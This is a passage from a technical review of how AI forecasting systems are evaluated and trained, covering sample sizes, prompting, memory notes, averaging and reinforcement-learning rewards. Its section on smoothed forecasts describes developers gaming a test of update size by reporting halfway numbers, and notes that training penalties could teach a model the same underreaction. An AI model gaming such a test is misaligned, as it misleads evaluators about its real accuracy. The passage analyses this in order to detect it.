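The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the 5% significance level. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) shows how much the standard deviation matters. It used 202 questions to test whether models forecast better after deliberating with one another, and scored the forecasts by log loss, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. When the models had the same information, deliberation improved the score by a statistically significant 0.020. When they had different information, the improvement was 0.022, but it was not significant because the differences varied twice as much. Detecting it reliably would have taken about 900 questions.

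If two systems' forecasts differ by 10 percentage points on every question, the standard deviation of the difference in their Brier scores is at most 0.10. If one system's forecasts match the true probabilities, its expected advantage is only 0.01, and detecting that could take nearly 800 questions. With 100 questions, a tester could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.028 or more, so a test of that size can expose serious faults but can't rank systems of similar skill.

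Adding forecast dates helps less than adding questions, because forecasts on the same question tend to be wrong together. An AI that misunderstands a question in January will probably still misunderstand it in March. Ten dates on each of 100 questions give 1,000 scores. If any two scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.6, these contain only as much information as about 156 independent ones:

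1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 156

The simplest way to allow for this is to resample whole questions. The tester draws 100 questions at random from the 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps every date for each question drawn, recalculates the gap between the systems, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The same method works for update size, excess movement or a slope.

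For every question they drew, Goel and colleagues also chose one of each agent's runs at random, so their error bands include differences between runs. Overlaps can remain even after this kind of care. Murphy's set of 400 contained only 355 distinct questions because some appeared on two forecast dates, and resampling the 400 treats the repeats as independent.

A tester should also avoid comparing scores only on the questions a system chose to update. In FutureSim, scores improved very quickly on the 46 questions that all five models revised, probably because strong evidence had appeared about them. A tester who looked only at these questions would overestimate how much updating helps in general.

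### Smoothed forecasts

Developers who know that testers reward small updates can produce them without improving the forecasts. The easiest way is to report a number halfway between the last report and the model's new forecast. This turns system A's series of 40, 55, 30, 50 and 20% into 40, 47.5, 38.8, 44.4 and 32.2%. Its update size falls from 22.5 to 8.5 points, close to C's 7, but its Brier score barely moves, going from 0.169 to 0.167.

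Smoothing makes forecasts much less accurate when the news is decisive. Suppose an AI forecasts 20% on the first two of six dates, and then a court ruling makes 90% the right forecast for the remaining four.

| | Unsmoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 20, 20, 90, 90, 90, 90% | 20, 20, 55, 72.5, 81.3, 85.6% |
| Distinct forecasts | 2 | 5 |
| Update size | 70 points | 16 points |
| Expected Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.253 | 0.280 |

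The smoothed series has small, frequent updates, like those of the best human forecasters, but its forecasts are worse on every date after the ruling. Smoothing can also hide excess movement, because one large update adds much more to movement than several small ones that add up to the same change. Penalizing movement during training could teach a model to smooth its forecasts in the same way.

Smoothing can be detected because each update predicts the next. In the example, the updates after the ruling are 35, 17.5, 8.8 and 4.4 points, each half the one before. A rational forecaster's last update doesn't predict the next one on average, so a tester can fit a line through pairs of successive updates and check whether its slope is zero. The halfway rule in the example gives a slope of about 0.5. Noise pushes the slope below zero and could cancel the effect, so the tester should average several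 runs first. The test also has to include the outcomes. Otherwise, a forecast that rightly falls as a deadline approaches without news, like C's, would look like smoothing.

Some smoothing is legitimate. If an AI's forecasts are noisy, blending today's forecast with yesterday's may improve its score. Averaging several runs on the same date is usually better, because it reduces the noise without delaying the response to news.

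The main score should therefore be accuracy over the whole period. FutureSim's time-weighted score, for example, averages an agent's score over every day that a question is open, counting a day without a forecast as zero. An agent that takes four days to report what it already believes loses points on each of those days. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It remains proper when averaged over dates fixed in advance.

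Adding a limit on update size would remove the incentive for forecasters to report their true probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold can make it worthwhile to report other probabilities. A prize for the winner can have the same effect. MacKay was leading a football forecasting tournament in a university mathematics department with a few games to go, and switched to more cautious probabilities than those already calculated, to protect the lead. The new probabilities turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers', which the person in second place had been submitting throughout.

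## Prompts and working memory that change how an AI updates

The easiest ways to correct a fault in an AI's updating don't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A developer can reword the prompt, have the agent keep a written record of its forecast and evidence, or run the agent several times and average the answers. Rewording has done little for accuracy, and some prompts for explicit updating have made forecasts worse. A written record clearly helped two of the three models in the most careful test. Averaging reliably reduces noise, but it can't correct an AI's failure to update on news.

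### Prompts that ask for better reasoning

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The team included Tetlock and Mellers of the Good Judgment Project. Each model answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after its training data ended. The models had no search tool and made one forecast per question with each prompt.

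The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0 and 100%. The other 37 prompts added or changed a few sentences. The table shows six of them, with the change in Brier score (on a 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better) and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

| Prompt | What it asks the model to do | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Give a probability | – | 13.4 points |
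| Frequency | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Superforecaster persona | Act as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | 17.1 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior and update it for each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
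| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers and pick the best | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

Only the last two prompts differed significantly from the control in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. The evidence that base rates help is weaker. The table of results seems to correct for multiple tests twice, but even with a single correction, the p-value is 0.13 for the frequency prompt and 0.25 for the base-rate prompt. Both prompts were significant in a simpler analysis, which treated nearly 400 forecasts on the same 100 questions as independent. Even if the gains are real, they are small compared with the models' average scores of 0.208 to 0.227.

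It is surprising that the Bayesian prompt did harm, because Bayes' rule is the correct way to update. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The prompt probably made this worse by asking for a new probability after each piece of information without supplying any information, so the models had to recall their own evidence. A model that lists four related facts and updates on each can easily count the same evidence several times and end up too far from 50%.

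A second experiment added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the best earlier ones and prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools. None was significantly better than the control. One was significantly worse, by 0.023, although superforecasters had written it. With this prompt, the model has to state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds supposing that each is true, and then settle on final odds. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the related statements are. Without those estimates, it can't use the new odds to tell whether its original forecast was too high or too low, and imagining events that would make a "yes" more likely may just raise the forecast. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, compared with 38% for a prompt that combined base rates and frequencies.

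These experiments tested only first forecasts. No model saw news or returned to a question, so the results don't show how a base-rate or Bayesian prompt would affect a series of forecasts. The models are also old, and no one appears to have repeated the study on newer ones. The closest recent test, in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), compared asking for a football score before the probabilities with asking for the probabilities first. The average difference in Brier score was −0.0008 (95% confidence interval −0.0044 to 0.0029).

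Lu and Zhang came closer to testing how a model responds to news. They gave a small Qwen model a prompt that stressed base rates and warned against speculative articles, along with fewer, more relevant articles. Its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, and its average forecast fell from 49% to 39%, closer to the 15% of events that happened. But when they added five balanced articles, its forecasts rose by 7 points, compared with 3.6 points with the original prompt and articles. The new articles were probably a larger share of what it read, so the prompt may not have caused the larger rise. Still, the changes that improved its forecasts on average did not improve its response to uninformative articles.

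### A written record of the forecast

Murphy's agent keeps a belief state, which it rewrites as it researches a question. The record holds a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against the event, and the questions the agent still wants to answer. One forecast proceeds as follows:

1. The agent receives the question, the cutoff date for news and a starting estimate. This is the market price if there is one, or a base rate for questions about data series. If neither is available, the agent starts at 50%.
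2. The model fills in the belief state and chooses an action, such as searching the web, reading pages it has found or fetching data.
3. The software carries out the action, removes results that contain later information, and shows the model the rest.
4. The model rewrites the belief state in light of the new result, explains why the probability changed or stayed the same, and chooses the next action.
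5. The agent repeats this until it chooses to submit a forecast, up to a limit of ten steps. If it runs out of steps, the software uses the last recorded probability.

The model reads everything and writes down a new probability, without using a formula to calculate it from the old one. Murphy describes the process as inspired by Bayes' rule rather than an application of it. The record may help because search results pile up, and a model can lose track of an important fact from eight pages earlier. Having to list the evidence against its forecast could also keep the model from overlooking that evidence.

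Murphy ran the same agent with and without the record on 400 ForecastBench questions. Both versions had the same tools and could see all their earlier searches. Each forecast was the average of five runs and was scored on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Model | All questions, without record | All questions, with record | Change (95% interval) | Market questions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
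| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 | +3.0 (1.95 to 4.25) | 78.9 → 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 | +2.0 (1.12 to 3.02) | 79.1 → 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 | −0.4 (−0.86 to 0.002) | 80.4 → 79.8 |

Nearly all the gains came from market questions, where the agent's starting estimate was the market price. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored 81.5. After doing research, all three models did worse than this without the record, but the two Gemini models beat it with the record. A plausible explanation is that the record kept them from abandoning a good starting forecast on weak evidence. Murphy suggests that it may also have led to better searches, but could not test this.

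The record also reduced the noise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on market questions, from 9.4 to 3.0 points, but this explains little of the improvement. When five runs are averaged, noise of 9.4 points adds about 0.002 to the Brier score (0 to 1 scale), while the score on these questions improved by about 0.020, from 0.045 to 0.025. Even if the noise was concentrated in a few questions, most of the gain must have come from better forecasts. It isn't clear why GPT-5.4 didn't benefit.

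A record can also raise scores just by preventing failed runs. In earlier experiments with the model Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted a forecast on 6% of market questions without the record and 82% with it. The software scored failed runs as forecasts of 50%, so the record seemed to improve forecasting greatly. For that reason, Murphy left these results out of the comparison.

If the belief state is a good summary, the agent might not need its older search results. Murphy tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 new questions. One version received its full history, while the other received only the question, its latest record and the newest result. Among the 92 questions on which every run finished, the short-memory version scored 75.1 and the full-history version scored 72.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so the short memory may help or make no difference. Discarding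 the history looks unlikely to cause a large loss, at least within a ten-step session.

### One question, step by step

The earlier WorldAtlas question, about the name "Gulf of America", shows how the record changes during research. The run that ended at 28% went through these stages:

| Step | Recorded probability | What the agent did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | No information |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
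| 2 | 65% | The president had signed an order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–8 | 65% | Several searches settled nothing |
| 9 | 65% | WorldAtlas uses static map images |
| 10 | 28% | Submitted, reasoning that static sites take one to three years to update |

The three changes average 47 points, more than four times the average update of a superforecaster, but the comparison is unfair to the agent. The software set the starting forecast to 50% because the question had no market price, so the first drop replaced a default. The agent also made all three changes in one sitting, whereas a person who spent an hour reading the same pages before entering 28% would have recorded a first forecast and no updates.

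The second jump, from 5% to 65%, is harder to defend. It multiplies the odds by 35, which is justified only if the order and the Google Maps change were 35 times as likely if WorldAtlas was going to follow within months as they were if it wasn't. The 5% was probably also too low, since it was based on treating a presidential order like any other renaming attempt.

The agent made the final drop without a new search. It already had the information about the static images at step 9, but it drew the conclusion only when it had to commit to an answer. A tester who saw only the submitted forecast would have missed this delay. In the other four runs, the agent did not identify the problem with the maps, and the average forecast of all five runs was 57%. The website did not make the change, so the average scored 0.32 and this run scored 0.08.

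### Notes that last for weeks

Murphy's record lasts for one research session, but an agent that returns to a question needs notes that carry over from one date to the next. Ye and colleagues gave 12 models a notebook with their current assessment, the evidence for it and open questions. On each new date, the models saw their most recent notebook but none of their earlier searches. Six models had better Brier scores with the notebook, and six had worse.

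The notebook did not make forecasts improve faster as news arrived. Between the first and last third of an event's life, the average Brier score (0 to 2 scale) improved by 0.059 with the notebook and by 0.064 without it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored better with the notebook, mainly because it produced fewer unusable answers. When it gave a valid forecast both with and without the notebook, the scores were almost identical.

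The clearest benefit of a notebook was lower cost. All five proprietary models cost less to run with one, with a median saving of 24%. GPT-5.5's cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90 per forecast. The savings were largest when little had happened since the last date, which would make sense if the notes save the agent from repeating its research.

What a model writes down may matter more than whether it has a notebook. Across 12 models, those that recorded more new evidence also improved more between their first and last forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The number of searches correlated less with improvement, at 0.31. With so few models, this could simply mean that stronger models are better at both recording evidence and improving their forecasts.

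In the ForecastGym tests, Tao and colleagues also found that memory mainly made forecasts steadier. Keeping notes gave about the same accuracy as rereading all the evidence on every date, while using half as much input text. In FutureSim, by contrast, all three models that Goel and colleagues tested did worse without notes. Those agents had to follow hundreds of questions at once, which may make notes more useful.

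Memory can also carry lessons from one question to another. The system in *ForecastCompass* (2026) compares its forecasts on resolved questions with the outcomes, then stores useful predictive factors and lessons about calibration. This improved accuracy and calibration on later questions. Such a memory could help an agent judge how much a certain kind of news usually matters, though better scores alone don't show that it did.

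### Averaging several runs

Averaging is the most dependable of these methods because its benefit follows from arithmetic. For any set of forecasts on one question:

average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the runs

Suppose two runs give 20% and 40%, and the event doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 30%, scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. The average forecast never scores worse than the runs do on average, but it can score worse than the best run, as it did on the WorldAtlas question.

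*AIA Forecaster* calls combining runs "not optional", but the gain depends on how noisy the agent is. Averaging five runs should improve the Brier score by about 0.007 when the noise is 9.4 points, but by only 0.0007 when it is 3.0 points, so an agent that keeps a good record has less to gain.

Averaging several runs makes a forecast series smoother because independent errors partly cancel. If an agent's best estimate never changes but each run has 9.4 points of noise, its forecasts on two dates will differ by about 11 points on average. Superforecasters' average update is the same size, so an agent could match them on that measure without reacting to anything. Averaging five runs per date would cut these false updates to about 5 points.

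A smoother series isn't necessarily more responsive. If all five runs ignore an important report, so does their average. If only some of them find it, the average moves too little. Suppose every run is at 20% on Monday, and a court ruling on Tuesday makes 80% the right forecast. Two runs have found the ruling and moved to 80% by the end of Tuesday, three by Wednesday and all five by Thursday. The average goes from 20% to 44%, 56% and 80%. It reaches the right forecast two days late, although its gradual rise looks like a careful forecaster's updating. The median would stay at 20% on Tuesday and jump to 80% on Wednesday.

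Sharing what each run found could reduce the delay. The method in *AIA Forecaster* passes the reasoning from every run to a final model, which can search again to settle disagreements. When Murphy tried this in preliminary tests, it did worse than a simple average. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* found that forecasts improved when three different models reviewed one another's forecasts, but not when the three were copies of the same model. Copies probably make too many of the same mistakes to correct each other.

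Murphy got slightly better results by averaging the runs' log-odds instead of their probabilities, which keeps the combined forecast further from 50% when the runs agree. It also reduces the effect of failed runs. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and counts as 50%, averaging probabilities gives 86% and averaging log-odds gives 91%.

### Would base rates shrink later updates?

The course that taught human forecasters to begin with base rates also made their updates smaller, probably because better first forecasts left less to correct. Teaching an AI to begin with base rates could likewise make its updates smaller without making it more cautious about news.

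No published study appears to have tested this in series of AI forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues tested base-rate prompts only on single forecasts. Murphy supplied base rates for questions about data series, but they barely changed the agent's accuracy because it could find better data itself. Market prices helped a great deal as starting estimates, but unlike a base rate, a price already reflects current news.

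To test the idea, a researcher could give an agent the base rate before its first forecast on a random half of the questions, then show it the same kind of dated news on all of them. If the base rate works as it seems to in people, first forecasts should be more accurate, updates should be smaller, and final forecasts should be at least as good. Smaller updates with worse final forecasts would mean that the agent stayed too close to its starting number. That is a real risk, since most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* stayed close to the market data in their prompts, and a base rate from a badly chosen set of past cases would be a much worse anchor than market data.

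## Training a model to update in proportion to evidence

Training changes a model's weights, unlike prompts and notes. It usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and each kind of answer becomes more or less likely depending on the reward it received. This has made single forecasts more accurate, but nearly all the studies reward only one forecast per question. The best evidence that training improves revision comes from a task about recommending flights.

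### A reward for every date

Suppose the evidence on some date supports a probability of q, and the model reports p. If its reward is the negative of the Brier score (0 to 1 scale), its expected loss is:

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the honest probability is the best report. If the developer fixes the forecast dates in advance and adds up the scores, each report affects only its own score. The model therefore does best by reporting its honest probability on every date, whether that means moving by 70 points or not at all.

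If only the last of ten forecasts is scored, the model can leave the first nine at 50% without lowering its score. Most studies avoid this problem by asking for one forecast per question, based on the news up to a single date. A model that learned to do this perfectly would also produce a perfect series, because each forecast would be right for its date. But the training prompts never contain an earlier forecast, so training can't correct a habit of sticking to the old number or counting the same report twice.

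Even when forecasts are scored on every date, small updates improve the score only slightly. Outcomes are so noisy that the loss from missing a 5-point update would take about 1,500 questions to reach two standard errors. Training on outcomes should therefore correct large mistakes long before small ones.

### Penalising movement trains underreaction

A developer who wants an AI to revise like a superforecaster might subtract a penalty for large updates. If r is the previous report and k is the weight of the penalty, the expected loss becomes:

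expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q) + k(p − r)²

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best report:

p = (q + kr) ÷ (1 + k)

If the last report was 50%, the evidence now supports 70%, and k is 1, the model does best by reporting 60%. In general it makes only 1/(1 + k) of the correct update. If no more news arrives, it reports 65% on the next date and 67.5% on the one after, which is the same smoothing that developers can use to game a test of update size. (This assumes that each report earns its own reward. A model trained on the total over a long series would go to about 62% at first, because today's report is also the starting point for tomorrow's penalty.)

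Suppose the penalty is on the absolute size of the update instead of its square. With a weight of 0.2, the model does best by making every update 10 points too small, and by not updating at all when the evidence warrants a change of 10 points or less, so it would never respond to a single minor report.

The Brier score already discourages pointless movement, so neither penalty is needed for that purpose. Random noise with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, the figure for Murphy's agent without its written record, adds about 0.009 to the Brier score on each date, on average. A model can avoid this increase by reducing the noise in its forecasts, without reacting less to news.

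### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that updates correctly. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which one they wanted. After five rounds, a good assistant should have worked out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There are 624 possible users, so the program can start with equal probabilities for all of them and apply Bayes' rule exactly after each choice.

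The researchers created ten five-round conversations per user and used them to fine-tune three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One version of each model learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Another learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The models were trained only on flights. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the last round for Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in that order.

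| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37, 38, 37 | 61, 62, 53 | 76, 75, 68 |
| Hotels | 37, 41, 36 | 53, 56, 48 | 66, 65, 59 |
| Web shopping | 54, 59, 43 | 61, 63, 66 | 73, 70, 69 |

Choosing flights at random would be right 33% of the time, and the Bayesian program was right 81% of the time. Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, probably because the guesses contain less noise. In the first round, nobody can know what the user wants, so a model trained on the correct answer is learning to copy a choice it couldn't have inferred. The program's guess depends only on information the model has also seen. The noise would average out with unlimited examples, but it matters with a few thousand conversations.

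This study did measure revision. Untrained models hardly improved after the first round, while the trained ones kept improving. The Bayesian-trained models chose the same flight as the program about 80% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also checked whether Gemma responded more to stronger evidence. A user's choice between two flights shows more about how much they care about price when the flights differ only in price than when they differ in every way. The untrained model was not sensitive to this difference, the oracle-trained model was somewhat sensitive, and the Bayesian-trained model was considerably more so.

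*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of the same models to check whether their better recommendations came from a shortcut. The researchers could partly reconstruct the correct probabilities for the user's preferences, and the latest change in those probabilities, from the activity of the Bayesian-trained Gemma. The reconstruction was less accurate for the oracle-trained model. When they transplanted the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs into the oracle-trained one, its choices moved closer to the ideal, but not all the way. Bayesian training therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it uses them.

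Moving from flights to shopping is a real test of transfer, but both tasks involve inferring a person's tastes from their choices. The models recommended products rather than stating probabilities, so the results don't give a slope for their updates. The bigger obstacle for forecasting is that no program can calculate the ideal response to a news report. A developer could train on artificial evidence and test on real news, but the strongest models already handle artificial evidence almost perfectly. They still need to learn how strong a real report is, and this method has no teacher that can show them.

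### Reinforcement learning on resolved questions

Real outcomes can supply the missing information, because a model that regularly gives rumours too much weight will score worse. The table shows three studies that used real outcomes. The first two report Brier scores (0 to 1, lower is better). The third reports a logarithmic score on which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100.

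| Study | Model | Training questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated from news | 0.247 | 0.179 |
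| Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | 38.6 | 45.8 |

In the 2025 study, the model saw news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and made one forecast. Its final score combines seven runs, so averaging explains some of the gain. The model beat OpenAI's o1 (0.202) but not the market (0.151). In the 2026 study, the scores come from 293 Metaculus questions. Averaging can't explain the gain there, because taking the median of seven runs of the untrained model only improved its score to 0.239. But some of the gain may come from learning that most events don't happen. If a quarter of the events happen, always answering 25% scores 0.188.

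The third study is by Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic, which builds AI forecasters. Their agents researched each question once, and the model trained on the stored results. After training, the model performed slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. Training added 7 points with the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, and 3 points without them.

One of those tools could help with revision. The model describes when the event is likely to happen instead of stating a probability directly, and software calculates the chance that it happens before the deadline. The software could use the same description to lower the forecast as time passes, even if the model doesn't. Mantic used the tool only for single forecasts.

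The three studies tested accuracy, and the two by Turtel and colleagues also tested calibration. Each used one forecast date per question, so none measured revision. The same is true of two projects in which the agent does its own searches during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on live questions for eight consecutive days and found that its forecasts improved on a fixed set of 500 questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains on resolved Polymarket questions and hides the market price so that the agent can't earn rewards by copying it.

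### How training can produce overconfidence

The training method can distort even a proper score. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores, so that every question has a similar influence on training.

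Suppose the evidence supports 85%, and the model answers 85% once and 95% once. The 95% answer scores better by 0.02 if the event happens, and the 85% answer scores better by 0.18 if it doesn't. On average, the 85% answer scores better by 0.01. But dividing by the spread of the scores makes a small difference count as much as a large one, and the 95% answer scores better 85% of the time, so the training pushes the model towards 100%.

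This happened in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% are especially harmful for a forecaster that revises, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can move them.

The choice of score also matters for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise a forecast of 20% to 33% and a forecast of 95% to 97.4%. Under the Brier score, failing to update adds 0.018 to the expected penalty in the first case and 0.0006 in the second, a 30-fold difference. Under the log score, it adds 0.049 and 0.0075, a difference of only about sixfold. The log score therefore provides a stronger incentive to update near the extremes. But Jeen and colleagues found training more stable with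 the Brier score, possibly because its penalty for a wrong forecast can't exceed 1, while the log score's has no limit. *Do Your Own Research* cites a second paper by Jeen, Aitchison and others, *Reaching the Frontier of AI Forecasting with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for the same advantage in stability.

### Rewards for calibration

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence as well, and add a Brier score for it:

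reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

If an answer has a probability c of being correct and the model states that probability, the expected reward is c². The average reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely answer and accurately stating the probability that it is correct. In the experiments, this reward greatly improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on types of questions that the model hadn't trained on.

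Damani and colleagues collected one confidence rating per answer, so they did not test revision. A well-calibrated model may still revise poorly.

### Rewards for changing beliefs

A developer can also reward the change in belief itself. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, did this with the game of 20 Questions. After each answer, they measured the probability that the model gave to the secret word, and rewarded the question if that probability had risen:

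reward for a question = weight × (rise in the log of the probability, or zero if it fell)

The model also earned a reward for winning and a penalty for wasting turns. On 433 new words, a model with 4 billion parameters won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% after training only on wins and losses. A model with 1.7 billion parameters won 24.8%, compared with 16.5%.

This training teaches a model to ask informative questions, which would be useful for a forecasting agent that does its own searches, but it doesn't teach the model to update in proportion to evidence. Auzina and colleagues plotted how beliefs changed. The larger model's belief in the secret word rose faster after training, but they did not check whether the size of the changes matched the strength of the evidence in the answers.

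The same reward would encourage overreaction if it were applied to a forecaster's own reports. Suppose an event eventually happens, and a forecast goes from 40% to 80%, back to 40% and up to 80% again. Each rise adds 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) before weighting, and the fall subtracts nothing, so the total is twice what a single rise to 80% would earn. This matters less in 20 Questions because truthful answers seldom point away from the secret word. In the news, evidence for the wrong outcome is common, and a good forecaster has to follow it. If falls were subtracted, the fall and second rise would cancel out, but the total would depend on the difference between the last forecast and the first, so a model could increase its reward by starting with a bad forecast.

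*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) also rewards intermediate steps, by comparing actions that an agent took while holding the same belief. It addresses long tasks in general, not forecasting.

### Grading the update without the outcome

DeepForecaster, from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, is the closest anyone has come to training a forecaster to revise its forecasts. The agent researches a question in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes down its probabilities, evidence and plans, and the software deletes the raw search results. Another model, GLM-5.2, then grades the stage without access to the outcome. It gives 0 to 2 points on each of 15 criteria, which cover the searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities and the record. Among other things, it checks whether changes in probability reflect the evidence, and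 it accepts an unchanged forecast if the research gave no reason to revise it. If there is a serious fault, such as an invented fact, the whole stage scores −1.

The researchers argue for grading the process because outcomes are a noisy guide to the quality of reasoning. They examined 150 research sessions on 30 Polymarket questions and found that sessions with errors, such as overstated evidence or unsupported jumps in probability, produced correct predictions about as often as sessions without them. This fits their argument, but it could also mean that some of the errors did little harm.

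The trained model has 35 billion parameters. The table shows its Brier scores (0 to 1 scale) on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 Polymarket questions. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods.

| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search agent | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After imitating examples of staged research | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After grading, with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
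| After grading, with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

The best version beat GPT-5.5 on both sets, although GPT-5.5 used the ordinary search agent. But it is unclear how much the grading contributed. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the grading, and GRPO produced much smaller gains than PPO. Probabilities also count for only a fifth of the total grade, and that fifth covers more than updates. The model might have improved because it searched better or kept more accurate notes.

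The researchers found that scores generally improved from the first record to the last within a session. In one example, the agent changed its forecast after checking whether a reported price high fell within the question's period. The researchers did not give the agent its earlier forecast and test it again on later dates, or measure whether its updates were the right size. The method also depends on the judge, GLM-5.2. If it rates a jump from 20% to 50% as excessive when the evidence supports that jump, the model will learn to underreact, and the questions' outcomes will not correct the error.

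### Markets, crowds and the martingale property

Developers can train a model on the market price instead of the outcome, because the price is less noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* did this with models of up to 14 billion parameters. If the right forecast is 60%, the outcome is always 40 or 60 points away from it, with a standard deviation of 49 points. If the market price has random errors of about 5 points, one price is as informative as roughly 96 outcomes. But if the price is always 5 points too low, the model will learn that error, however many questions it sees. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes replacing outcomes with prices as trading variance for bias.

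Rewarding a model for matching the market's price changes would be worse than rewarding it for matching the price itself, because the right change in percentage points depends on the model's previous forecast. A better target might be the market price a week or two later. Slow traders will have caught up with today's news by then, and a rational forecast today should equal the expected later price.

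He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective and checking whether this also improves Brier scores, but they did not try it. The Martingale Score can't be the only objective, because a model that always answers with the base rate gets a perfect score. Adding it to the Brier score makes more sense, since honest forecasts do well on both.

Penalising excess movement separately for each series of forecasts would train the model to underreact. For a single series, excess movement equals the movement minus the uncertainty of the first forecast, so once that forecast is fixed, the model can lower the penalty only by reducing movement. Excess movement should be zero only on average over many questions, so a developer would have to penalise the square of that average, using large batches of questions.

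No published study appears to have trained a forecaster on whole series of forecasts, with a score for every date. Such training is already possible, because Ye and colleagues built their replays of past news for training as well as testing. In a simple experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model on a single random date per question and another on ten dates per question, with its earlier forecast and notes in the prompt. Both copies would make the same total number of forecasts. The researchers could then compare the copies' Brier scores on new series and the slopes of their updates against evidence of known strength.

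### The shortage of outcomes

Training data is the main bottleneck, according to *OpenForecaster*, a project that trains models on open-ended questions. To get more of it, developers have language models write questions about news from after the trained model's cutoff. This works well for single forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-OSS 120B.

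Scoring a model's forecasts on ten dates for each of 10,000 questions gives 100,000 rewards, but they depend on only 10,000 outcomes. Many of those outcomes are related, because one election or war can decide many questions. If the questions came in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same group, they would contain about as much information as 1,500 independent questions. A model could then learn that incumbents lose, or that oil prices rise, because this was true in the months it trained on.

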